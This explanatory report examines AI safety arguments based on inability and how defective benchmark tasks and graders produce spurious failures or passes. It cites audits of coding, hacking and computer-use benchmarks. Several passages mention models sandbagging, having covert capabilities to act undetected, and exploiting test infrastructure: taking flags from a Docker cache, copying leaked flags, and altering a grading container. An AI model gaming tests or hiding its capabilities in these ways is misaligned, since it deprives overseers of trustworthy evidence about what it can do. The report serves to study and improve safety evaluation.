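# The asymmetric cost of false negatives in AI safety arguments based on inability

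## What an inability argument claims and how tests support it

An inability argument is a safety argument that an AI model lacks the capability needed to cause some harm. Developers support it mostly with tests that the model fails. Suppose a developer gives a new model a hacking test of 20 tasks. The model fails all 20, and the developer concludes that it cannot carry out serious attacks. Later an engineer tries the tasks by hand and finds that six of them are impossible. In one, the server that the model had to break into never started, and in another, the file it had to find did not exist. Even a professional hacker would have failed those six, so they are not evidence that the model lacks hacking ability. The developer's conclusion therefore rests on the other 14 failures and assumes that none of those tasks is also broken.

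### From a harm to a list of failed tasks

The developer's conclusion would normally form one part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI catastrophes. Their version must show that the probability of a catastrophe during deployment stays below an accepted level, such as 0.1%. They sort the arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches that it is safe (deference).

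An inability argument claims that a model lacks the capability to be dangerous in any realistic setting, even if the developer publishes it with no restrictions. The argument is attractive because, if the claim is true, the model needs no safeguards. But a developer who relies on inability alone has no second barrier if the claim is false. In practice, developers tie the claim to a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, and argue that the model is below it.

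Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has listed the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are test tasks chosen so that a model unable to do them should also be unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, after further training aimed at those tasks, for example on human demonstrations.
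4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will stay unable during deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real attackers and with the AI system itself.

In one of their examples, an AI system steals the weights (the trained parameters) of a more powerful and misaligned one by gaining unauthorised access to the laboratory's servers over the network. The proxy task is to identify weaknesses in an authentication system, given a list of relevant information. The reasoning is that a model that fails even this task would be unable to carry out the whole theft.

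The inference rests on claims 2 and 3. If the model could do the dangerous thing, it could do the proxy task; it cannot do the proxy task; so it cannot do the dangerous thing. The logic is valid, but inferring that the model cannot do the task from a recorded failure requires another premise. Clymer and colleagues worry mainly about hidden ability here, since a model may do much better with careful prompting or may underperform on purpose. They propose fine-tuning to address both problems. The premise also fails if nobody could pass the task, but the list does not include this possibility.

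Their remedy does help with broken tasks, though mostly by accident. They suggest that red teamers produce the demonstrations by doing the proxy tasks themselves, and a red teamer who attempts an impossible task will soon discover that it can't be done. But a faulty grader can go unnoticed if nobody runs the demonstrations through it.

### Where the test results enter

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the inability argument for one domain, cyberattacks. It breaks the broad claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into claims narrow enough for evidence to settle.

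The argument is first divided into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the example Goemans and colleagues work through, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest risk models. They reason that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on the easiest tests. If the system fails those tests despite being capable of the tasks, the reassurance about harder attacks is unfounded too.

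The second step turns the risk model into proxy tasks, here one set for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, each with a threshold score that represents the apprentice's level. Developers can set the threshold by testing real people or by asking experts to estimate it, and the choice matters when some tasks are broken. Suppose experts estimate that an apprentice would solve 10 of 20 tasks, but six are impossible. A model with exactly the apprentice's skill will solve about half of the other 14, or about 7, and fall below the threshold. Real apprentices would also score about 7 on the same broken test, so a threshold based on their results would still allow a fair comparison.

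Test results enter the argument only at its lowest level, where the developer makes a claim such as "the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability discovery tasks" and offers the scores as evidence. Independent reviews or second analyses should rule out material errors in how evaluators ran the test or interpreted its results. The developer also claims, separately, that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues divide the ways this can go wrong into ordinary lack of effort and deliberate underperformance, and they assume, without evidence, that these two categories cover all the important sources of failure.

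A broken task belongs instead with the material errors, which get a couple of sentences in the template, while drawing out ability gets several paragraphs. Goemans and colleagues do tell evaluators to keep revising prompts and tools until they observe no "spurious failures", which would expose some broken tasks if somebody read why each run failed. They also concede that their claims are binary, so a claim counts as true once it is supported. The finding that six of 20 tasks were impossible weakens the support for the developer's claim without refuting it, and a true-or-false scheme cannot record that change. Goemans and colleagues list assigning probabilities as future work.

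### The parts of a task and the two errors

Many of these tests are for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a series of steps on their own. An agent task has four parts. The instructions state the goal. The environment is the computer system the model works in, including any files, servers and network connections the task needs. The tools, such as a command line or a web browser, let the model act on that environment. The grader, a program or a person, decides whether the model succeeded.

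Goemans and colleagues build their proxy tasks as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a "flag", usually a random string stored somewhere in the target system. The instructions might tell the model that a certain web server holds a flag. The model runs commands, reads the output and, if it finds a weakness, uses it to open the right file and submit the string. The grader checks whether the string matches a stored copy, which makes scoring fast and automatic. This all-or-nothing scoring also means that a model that completes nine of ten steps gets the same zero as one that never started, and that a single task defect, meaning a fault in the instructions, the environment or the grader, can turn a sound attempt into a recorded failure.

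Defects in a test can make its results overstate or understate capability. In this report, a "positive" result is one that shows the capability, much as a positive medical test indicates disease.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **The test records success** | Correct | False positive |
| **The test records failure** | False negative | Correct |

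A false negative occurs when the model breaks into the server and submits the right flag, but the grader has an outdated copy of the flag and marks the answer wrong. A false positive occurs when the task's builder has left the flag in a file that anyone can open, and the model submits it without breaking into anything. People often swap the two terms because a "positive" result sounds like good news in discussions of safety. The same documents also use the terms in other ways, as when developers say "false positive" to mean that a safety filter blocked a harmless request.

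In its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warns that one of its automatic graders may make both errors. The grader scores a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. It may exclude some valid approaches (false negatives) and pass some designs that would not yield a working virus (false positives). Anthropic plans to retire the test.

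A failure on one of the six impossible tasks in the opening example is a false negative only if the model could have done a working version of the task. If it could not, the record happens to be correct. The score is the same in both cases, so the failure doesn't show whether the model could do a working version.

Two rates measure how well a test distinguishes a model that has a capability from one that lacks it. Sensitivity is the probability that the test records success when the model has the capability, and the false pass rate is the probability that it records success when the model lacks it. An impossible task has a sensitivity of zero. If six tasks in a set of 20 are impossible, even a perfect hacker scores at most 70%.

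### Which inability claims remain in late 2026

In early 2025 inability was still the standard defence for releasing a model, though developers seldom spelled it out. In Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described laboratories as implicitly relying on low benchmark scores, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Clymer and colleagues had already rated tests of dangerous capabilities as weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities.

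The prediction came true for some claims. For others, developers now deny a higher level of capability than the one they used to deny.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case where an inability argument no longer holds. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical. In September 2026 it graded GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a first for its models, after the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). Both versions of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is High for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

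So OpenAI makes only the narrower claims that neither version reaches Critical outside cybersecurity and that Sol stays below High for self-improvement. These claims still rest partly on tests, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section of evaluations for the Critical level in biology. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that Astra was highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump, which is consistent with Astra being below Critical in biology but doesn't prove it.

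Of its inability claims, Anthropic kept the claim that its models could not take over AI research the longest, but the evidence for it weakened well before the company dropped it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) did not think that the risk report adequately supported its conclusion.

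Anthropic nevertheless kept the claim for Mythos 5.1 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the November decision, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. On 10 November, a day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

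Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still makes a related claim. It begins its argument about misaligned models by saying they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to act against their overseers without detection. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. A month later, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

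In biology, Anthropic distinguishes two thresholds. CB-1 is significant help to people with basic technical training in producing known chemical or biological weapons, and the company treats its recent models as past it. The safety argument at this threshold now relies on safeguards instead of inability, which makes it a control argument. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits protections in biology and cybersecurity with making the general release of Fable 5.2 possible. CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare experts a team would need to develop novel weapons. Anthropic maintains that its models fall short of this, and for Mythos 5.1 it pointed to weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Mowshowitz agreed that the 5.2 models fall short of CB-2 but asked what result would have counted as crossing it.

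Mythos 5.1 failed only one of the three older CB-1 evaluations, so they offer little support for an inability argument. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.22. The evaluation it failed was a DNA screening test whose grader Anthropic does not trust. The model met all five criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and even the lower of two concern levels required all ten. No decision depended on this result, because Anthropic already treated CB-1 as crossed.

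## Kinds of task defect, the errors they cause and how common they are

A task defect undermines an inability claim only when it makes a capable model fail. Defects that let a model pass without the capability make it look more dangerous than it is. Most kinds of defect cause mostly one of these errors, so it helps to sort them by error before asking how common they are. Nearly all the evidence comes from public benchmarks (sets of test tasks that anyone can run), especially coding benchmarks, whose tasks outsiders have checked one by one.

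### Defects that make capable models fail

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, shows how such defects arise. Each task starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source Python project, for which a programmer later wrote a fix. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees, and the model has to pass all of them. Some fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while others check that the repair has broken nothing else. But the projects' programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a correct fix that works differently.

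An overly strict test rejects correct work because of a detail that the instructions leave open. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint take account of type hints when it draws diagrams. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, although the instructions never mention it. A correct solution without a function of that name fails because the tests crash as they load.

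Other tests check for work that the instructions never requested. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the reported problem is that the function `nthroot_mod` misses one root of an equation. The original programmer fixed this and two other problems with the function at once, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the reported problem correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

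Misleading instructions cause models that follow them to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

Defects in hacking tests are usually more basic, such as offline servers and missing files. InterCode-CTF consists of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges from the practice site picoCTF. Some require connecting to a picoCTF server, and *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists seven whose servers no longer work. A typing error can also make a server unreachable. In a redistributed copy of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, one server's network name began with "crypto" instead of "crypt". Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in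 *Cyber-Zero*, found and repaired this error, and the Cybench team confirmed that the original benchmark does not have it.

These defects differ in severity. A task is impossible if a server the solver needs is down, but an overly strict test only lowers the task's sensitivity, because a model may happen to choose the function name the test requires.

### Defects that let a model pass without the capability

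A weak test checks too little. One task in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult work for agents, is to process customers' transaction records. Its grader compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) showed that a solution assigning every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

Leaked answers are another source of false positives. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave a hacking agent a web search tool and ran it on NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from a university-level competition. On the challenge "Insayne", the agent found a public Python package for working with the benchmark that contains all of its flags, installed it and printed the right one. Lee and colleagues counted 63 cases of copied flags and eight in which the agent used a published solution. The agent solved 24.07% of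 the challenges with web search and 12.59% without it. Lee and colleagues consider web search a normal part of hacking competitions, so removing the tool would have made the test less realistic.

A shortcut is a way of passing a task that its builder did not foresee. *Cybench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that an agent retrieved a flag from a cache in Docker, the software that isolates each task from the rest of the computer. Shortcuts can also affect a whole benchmark. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding and command-line benchmarks without solving any task. The exploit worked because the graders ran their tests in a container that the agent could alter, then accepted the output as valid.

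A single defective task can cause errors in both directions. *Cybench* recounts that when OpenAI tested its model o1-preview for cyber risk in 2024, one of the hacking challenges was broken, and the model completed it anyway through a weakness in the test infrastructure. The recorded success did not show the skill that the challenge was meant to test. A less resourceful model would have failed, and its failure would have looked the same as a failure on a working challenge.

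### OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench that OpenAI published in August 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3% in total. OpenAI drew the 500 Verified tasks from the rest.

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for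 the most capable model or person. The tests were too strict in 49 of these tasks and checked for unstated requirements in 26, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Few of those can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, though it may have solved some from memory. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks.

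The design of the audit also made weak tests, which accept wrong fixes, hard to find, because nobody had a reason to check a task that a model had passed. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate study that looked for weak tests and found them in 26 of the 500 tasks, about 5%. Known defects that fail good work therefore outnumber those that pass bad work by about three to one, in a benchmark where three experts had already vetted every task.

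OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks but takes them from project histories in much the same way. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its code repository, running tests and studying how models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before looking at the filter's analysis.

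The agent-assisted review marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken, and the engineers marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so any defects in those would add to the count.

The reviewers agreed less about what was wrong with the tasks. They differed most over low-coverage tests, OpenAI's name for tests weak enough to let an incomplete fix pass. The agent-assisted review found these in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers found them in 9.4% (about 69 tasks). Most of the other 170 or 180 broken tasks have overly strict tests, unstated requirements or misleading instructions, so false negatives are the main danger on either count. The filter may have exaggerated the imbalance, because it worked partly from records of failed attempts, and there are no such records for a weak test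 that every model passes.

### How a model can score 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks are broken

In the eight months before the audit, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. "Broken" therefore cannot mean "unsolvable", because 200 unsolvable tasks would leave only 531, and even a perfect model would score 72.6%.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
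| Tasks marked broken | 200 | 249 |
| Highest possible score if all of these were unsolvable | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks that the best model must have passed | At least 56 | At least 105 |
| The same, leaving out low-coverage tests | At least 26 | At least 36 |

The minimums in the third row assume that the model passed every sound task. If it failed some of those, it must have passed even more of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests make tasks easier to pass, but this explains only part of the result. Even if the model passed every task with a low-coverage test, it must also have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks whose defects should have made it fail (last row).

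Some of these passes may have been lucky or well-informed guesses. An overly strict test rejects many correct solutions but accepts those that happen to match the original. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might guess the missing function name in the pylint task.

Models may also have memorised or copied answers. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these, from Django, a toolkit for building websites, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found less evidence of memorised answers on SWE-Bench Pro. But The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped that benchmark in June 2026 after finding that models had copied solutions from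 the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

The highest score that a fully capable model can expect therefore depends on two numbers. If *d* is the share of tasks that are defective and *q* is the model's average chance of passing a defective task, then

highest expected score = (1 − *d*) + *d* × *q*.

A defect rate of *d* limits scores to 1 − *d* only if *q* is zero. A model can reach 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro only if *q* is at least 0.28 using the agent-assisted count of broken tasks, or at least 0.42 using the engineers' count.

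An evaluator should not assume these values of *q* for a test of dangerous capabilities. If the tasks are new and private, a model cannot recall a published fix or copy one from the commit history, so the same overly strict test would fail capable models more often than it does on SWE-Bench Pro. If the defects are mainly dead servers, *q* will be close to zero, and the ceiling will be close to 1 − *d*.

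### Errors in official graders

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to build a system that writes graders automatically, and to do that they needed to know how far they could trust existing graders. They tested the official graders of six agent benchmarks on solutions of known quality. Every grader should pass the reference solution, which the task's author supplies, and fail an empty attempt. Where they could, they also tried near-misses, such as the reference solution with one step removed, and correct solutions that differed from the reference in harmless ways.

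| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks checked | Errors confirmed by running solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional and scientific work | 82 | 27 graders pass a wrong solution or fail a correct one |
| τ²-bench | Customer service for airlines and banks | 146 | 33 pass a near-miss; on 24 more, an empty attempt passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 106 | 36 give full marks to an incomplete solution |
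| MCP-Atlas | Use of software tools | 500 | 72 verdicts change when the same answer goes in twice; 47 correct paraphrases fail |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 33 usable of 66 | 6 pass a faulty result |
| TB-Science | Scientific research | 39 usable of 70 | 3 pass a faulty result |

Most of the errors make graders too lenient. For Agents' Last Exam, an AI agent read the graders' code and listed suspected faults, and a second agent tried to refute them. Of the 158 faults it could not refute, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Most of the rest were missing checks and crashes. A model that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of the τ²-bench tasks. Artificial Analysis adopted DeepSWE to replace SWE-Bench Pro. Zhang and colleagues think DeepSWE has the strongest graders of the six, but a third of its graders give full marks to a solution with a piece missing.

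OpenAI found mainly defects that cause correct work to fail, while Zhang and colleagues found mainly graders that accept incorrect work. Both can be right, because their methods tend to expose different defects. OpenAI reviewed tasks that models had failed or that a filter had flagged as suspicious. On DeepSWE and the two command-line benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues tested graders with damaged copies of the reference solution, which exposes lenient graders but not strict ones. On τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas, they also submitted correct answers in a different form. No τ²-bench grader rejected one, but the only variation tested there was a harmless extra step. On MCP-Atlas, an AI judge scores all 500 tasks, and it rejected correct paraphrases on 47 of them. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, yet on 100 tasks it failed answers that were off by 4%. Because every task depends on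 that judge, its errors are a shared fault, which can make many tasks fail together.

A task can also cause false negatives by working on its author's system but not on an evaluator's, and the "usable" figures in the table leave out these failures. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Terminal-Bench reference solutions on their own systems, 22 of the 66 failed their own tests, ten more produced no verdict, and one environment would not build. They attributed these problems to their setup and excluded the tasks instead of counting them as defects, which was reasonable for an audit of graders. But evaluators who ran a model in that setup without first trying the reference solutions could record failures on half the benchmark, whatever the model's ability.

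Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, give broader but rougher estimates. They had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 42.2% for safety and alignment, the highest of nine fields. Complicated grading was the main problem in the safety benchmarks, where about half of the issues concerned the grader.

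Experts checked 56 of the agent's major findings and fully confirmed 73% of them. If that held for the safety benchmarks, their defect rate would fall from 42.2% to about 31%, but the checked findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks and may not be typical. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently decided to repair. The safety category mixes hacking tests with tests of other risks, so 42.2% is not a defect rate for dangerous-capability tests. There is some evidence that defects tend to lower scores, because average scores rose by nearly 10% on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 when Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with issues.

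### Defects in hacking benchmarks

Capture-the-flag challenges avoid most grader problems because the grader only compares two strings. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this kind of simple, executable check as an advantage of cybersecurity tasks over coding tasks. The defects researchers have found in hacking benchmarks are mostly in the environment, and they usually make a challenge impossible.

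Wei and colleagues list ten of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks as unusable. Seven have dead servers, one lacks a file, and two have flags that appear only in images. Zhuo and colleagues used a later copy with the missing file restored and excluded the other nine. Whether the two image tasks are defective depends on the model, since a model that can see images might well solve them.

Estimates of how many tasks in NYU CTF Bench are faulty can depend heavily on who checks them. Zhuo and colleagues found ten faulty challenges among 200, or 5%. They repaired two and gave up on the other eight, seven of which lacked the configuration needed to start a server. Fan and colleagues later ran their own experiments on the remaining 192. Lee and colleagues started from 210 challenges and listed 26 as problematic, but five of these were apparently unusual by design, with fake flags or hidden files. Of the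 other 21, or 10%, nine lacked the files needed to start the challenge, seven pointed to unreachable addresses, and five lacked other essential parts. Lee and colleagues could not repair any of those last five.

The two teams' lists contain 27 faulty challenges between them, about 13% of the benchmark, but only four appear on both. Such a small overlap suggests that neither team found every faulty challenge. The teams may also have used different copies of the benchmark, which could explain some of the differences between their lists. They disagreed about at least one challenge, a task about ransomware. Zhuo and colleagues added a missing configuration file to it, while Lee and colleagues decided that it was as its author intended.

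*Cybench* describes precautions against both errors. Each task comes with a solution script, which the benchmark's maintainers run automatically to confirm that the task still works, and an automatic probe checks that every task server is running. But these checks cover only the maintainers' own version, and the wrongly named server was in someone else's copy.

The strongest models now score far too high on these benchmarks for anyone to use the results to argue that they can't hack. The defect rates are still a useful guide to how often tasks of this kind break, since a private hacking test needs the same kinds of servers, files and network settings.

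### What developers have disclosed about their own tests

Very few defect rates are public for the tests that developers and government institutes use to look for dangerous capabilities. Most disclosures are single cases, such as the broken challenge in OpenAI's evaluation of o1-preview and Anthropic's admission that it does not trust the grader of its DNA screening test. METR has excluded tasks that it considered problematic. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), a study of InterCode-CTF, left out some unsolvable tasks and noted that Google DeepMind had also excluded some. None of these disclosures gives a defect rate for a private test of hacking, biology or AI research.

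For biology, the closest public evidence comes from scientific benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI models to audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific research. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the issues raised, including some that made tasks unsolvable. Tu and colleagues also audited 50 tasks from BixBench, a computational biology benchmark. Experts had already listed 24 issues in those tasks, according to Wang and colleagues, and the AI audit found defects they had missed. The BixBench audit cost less than $15, so expense is not a good reason to skip such checks. But analysing biological data is very different from helping someone to make a weapon, and these figures count issues rather than defective tasks, so one task may be counted several times.

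The coding audits are the nearest equivalent for AI research, and they are directly relevant to safety decisions. OpenAI calls tracking progress in autonomous software engineering an important part of its Preparedness Framework, which contains its High and Critical levels. In its second audit, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can give a false picture of capabilities, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities".

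Anyone who has not audited a private test can only estimate its defect rate from public tests. Those rates are 5% or 10% for NYU CTF Bench, at least 16% for SWE-bench Verified, and between 27% and 34% for SWE-Bench Pro. Private tests could have fewer defects, because experts often write the tasks specifically for the test instead of adapting old code changes or competition puzzles. They could also have more, because outsiders found most of the defects in the public hacking benchmarks, and few outsiders ever see a private test.

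## Spurious failures and how to tell them from real ones

The defect rate of a public test is the share of its tasks that are defective. An inability claim rests on the tasks a model fails, and the share of those failures that are spurious is usually higher than the defect rate. That share also depends on how capable the model is.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 10 of which nobody could solve. A weak model passes 20% of the 90 sound tasks, so it fails 72 of them as well as the 10 unsolvable ones. Of its 82 failures, 10 (12%) are spurious. A strong model passes 90% of the sound tasks. It fails only nine of them, plus the same 10 unsolvable ones, so 53% of its 19 failures are spurious. In general, if a fraction *d* of the tasks is unsolvable and the model passes a fraction *p* of the sound ones, then

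spurious share of failures = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)).

| Pass rate on sound tasks | 5% of tasks unsolvable | 10% unsolvable | 30% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 46% |
| 90% | 34% | 53% | 81% |
| 99% | 84% | 92% | 98% |

Failures therefore become weaker evidence of inability as models improve, even if the test set never changes. An evaluator who found that nearly all of an old model's failures were real cannot assume the same of a newer model's. For the same reason, the faulty tasks in OpenAI's first audit made up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified but 59.4% of the tasks that o3 struggled with.

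The formula assumes that a defect always makes the model fail. If the model has an average chance *q* of passing a defective task, the spurious share is *d*(1 − *q*) / (*d*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)), which is lower.

Some spurious failures are not false negatives, because the model would have failed even if the task had worked. If the 10 unsolvable tasks had worked and had been as hard as the others, the weak model would have solved about two of them, so only about 2% of its failures are false negatives. The strong model would have solved nine, so 47% of its failures are false negatives. A model that can do none of the tasks has no false negatives, and the spurious share of its failures equals the defect rate. But an evaluator doesn't know *p* in advance and has to estimate it from the same results.

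Some failures on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, were spurious. When the benchmark was created, the best agents scored about 20%, and the faults in its grading were hard to notice. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the coding tool Claude Code, failing 10 of 45 tasks. The benchmark's builders then checked its answers by hand. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, only two of the failures were real, and the score rose to 95%. Some graders had penalised tiny rounding differences, others had rejected valid readings of vague instructions, and one task needed a dataset that was no longer online.

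*FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can set up software for deployment, gives a smaller example. Claude Opus 5 solved 11 of the first 12 tasks, and its only failure led the benchmark's builders to find a defect in that task.

### An audit of 150 failed computer-use runs

These examples each involve one strong agent. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (July 2026) drew a broader sample of 150 public records of runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Each record includes the agent's reasoning, its actions and screenshots.

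Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run as a real failure, a grader error, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues accepted the models' shared verdict.

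Of the 150 recorded failures, 23 (15.3%; 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were judged spurious. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures checked | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
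| WebArena | Websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The faults vary by benchmark. WebArena's graders compare text, and one marked an agent wrong when it had correctly listed five book recommendations. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some encountered a search engine that didn't work or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). One OSWorld task requires agents to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

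WorkArena's graders check specific records in a business database, and the audit found no wrong verdicts in a sample of 24 runs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If one verdict in 20 were wrong, a sample of this size would still contain no errors 29% of the time. Checking the final state of a system also doesn't guarantee good grading, since OSWorld's graders do this too and rejected eight valid solutions.

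The 15.3% is the share of failures that were spurious, not the share of all runs that were wrongly scored. If the agents had passed 40% of their runs, for example, about 9% of all runs would have been wrongly scored. If the same faults also blocked about 9% of a much stronger agent's runs, and that agent passed 90% of the rest, about half of its failures would be spurious.

The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for differences between reviewers, which were large. On the 104 runs that everyone judged, one AI model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, and one group of people marked 20.2%. The other model and the other group both marked 13.5%. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every case on which the models had disagreed. Still, an evaluator who relied on a single reviewer could have reported an error rate less than half that of an evaluator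 who relied on a different one.

### Reference solutions and human solvers

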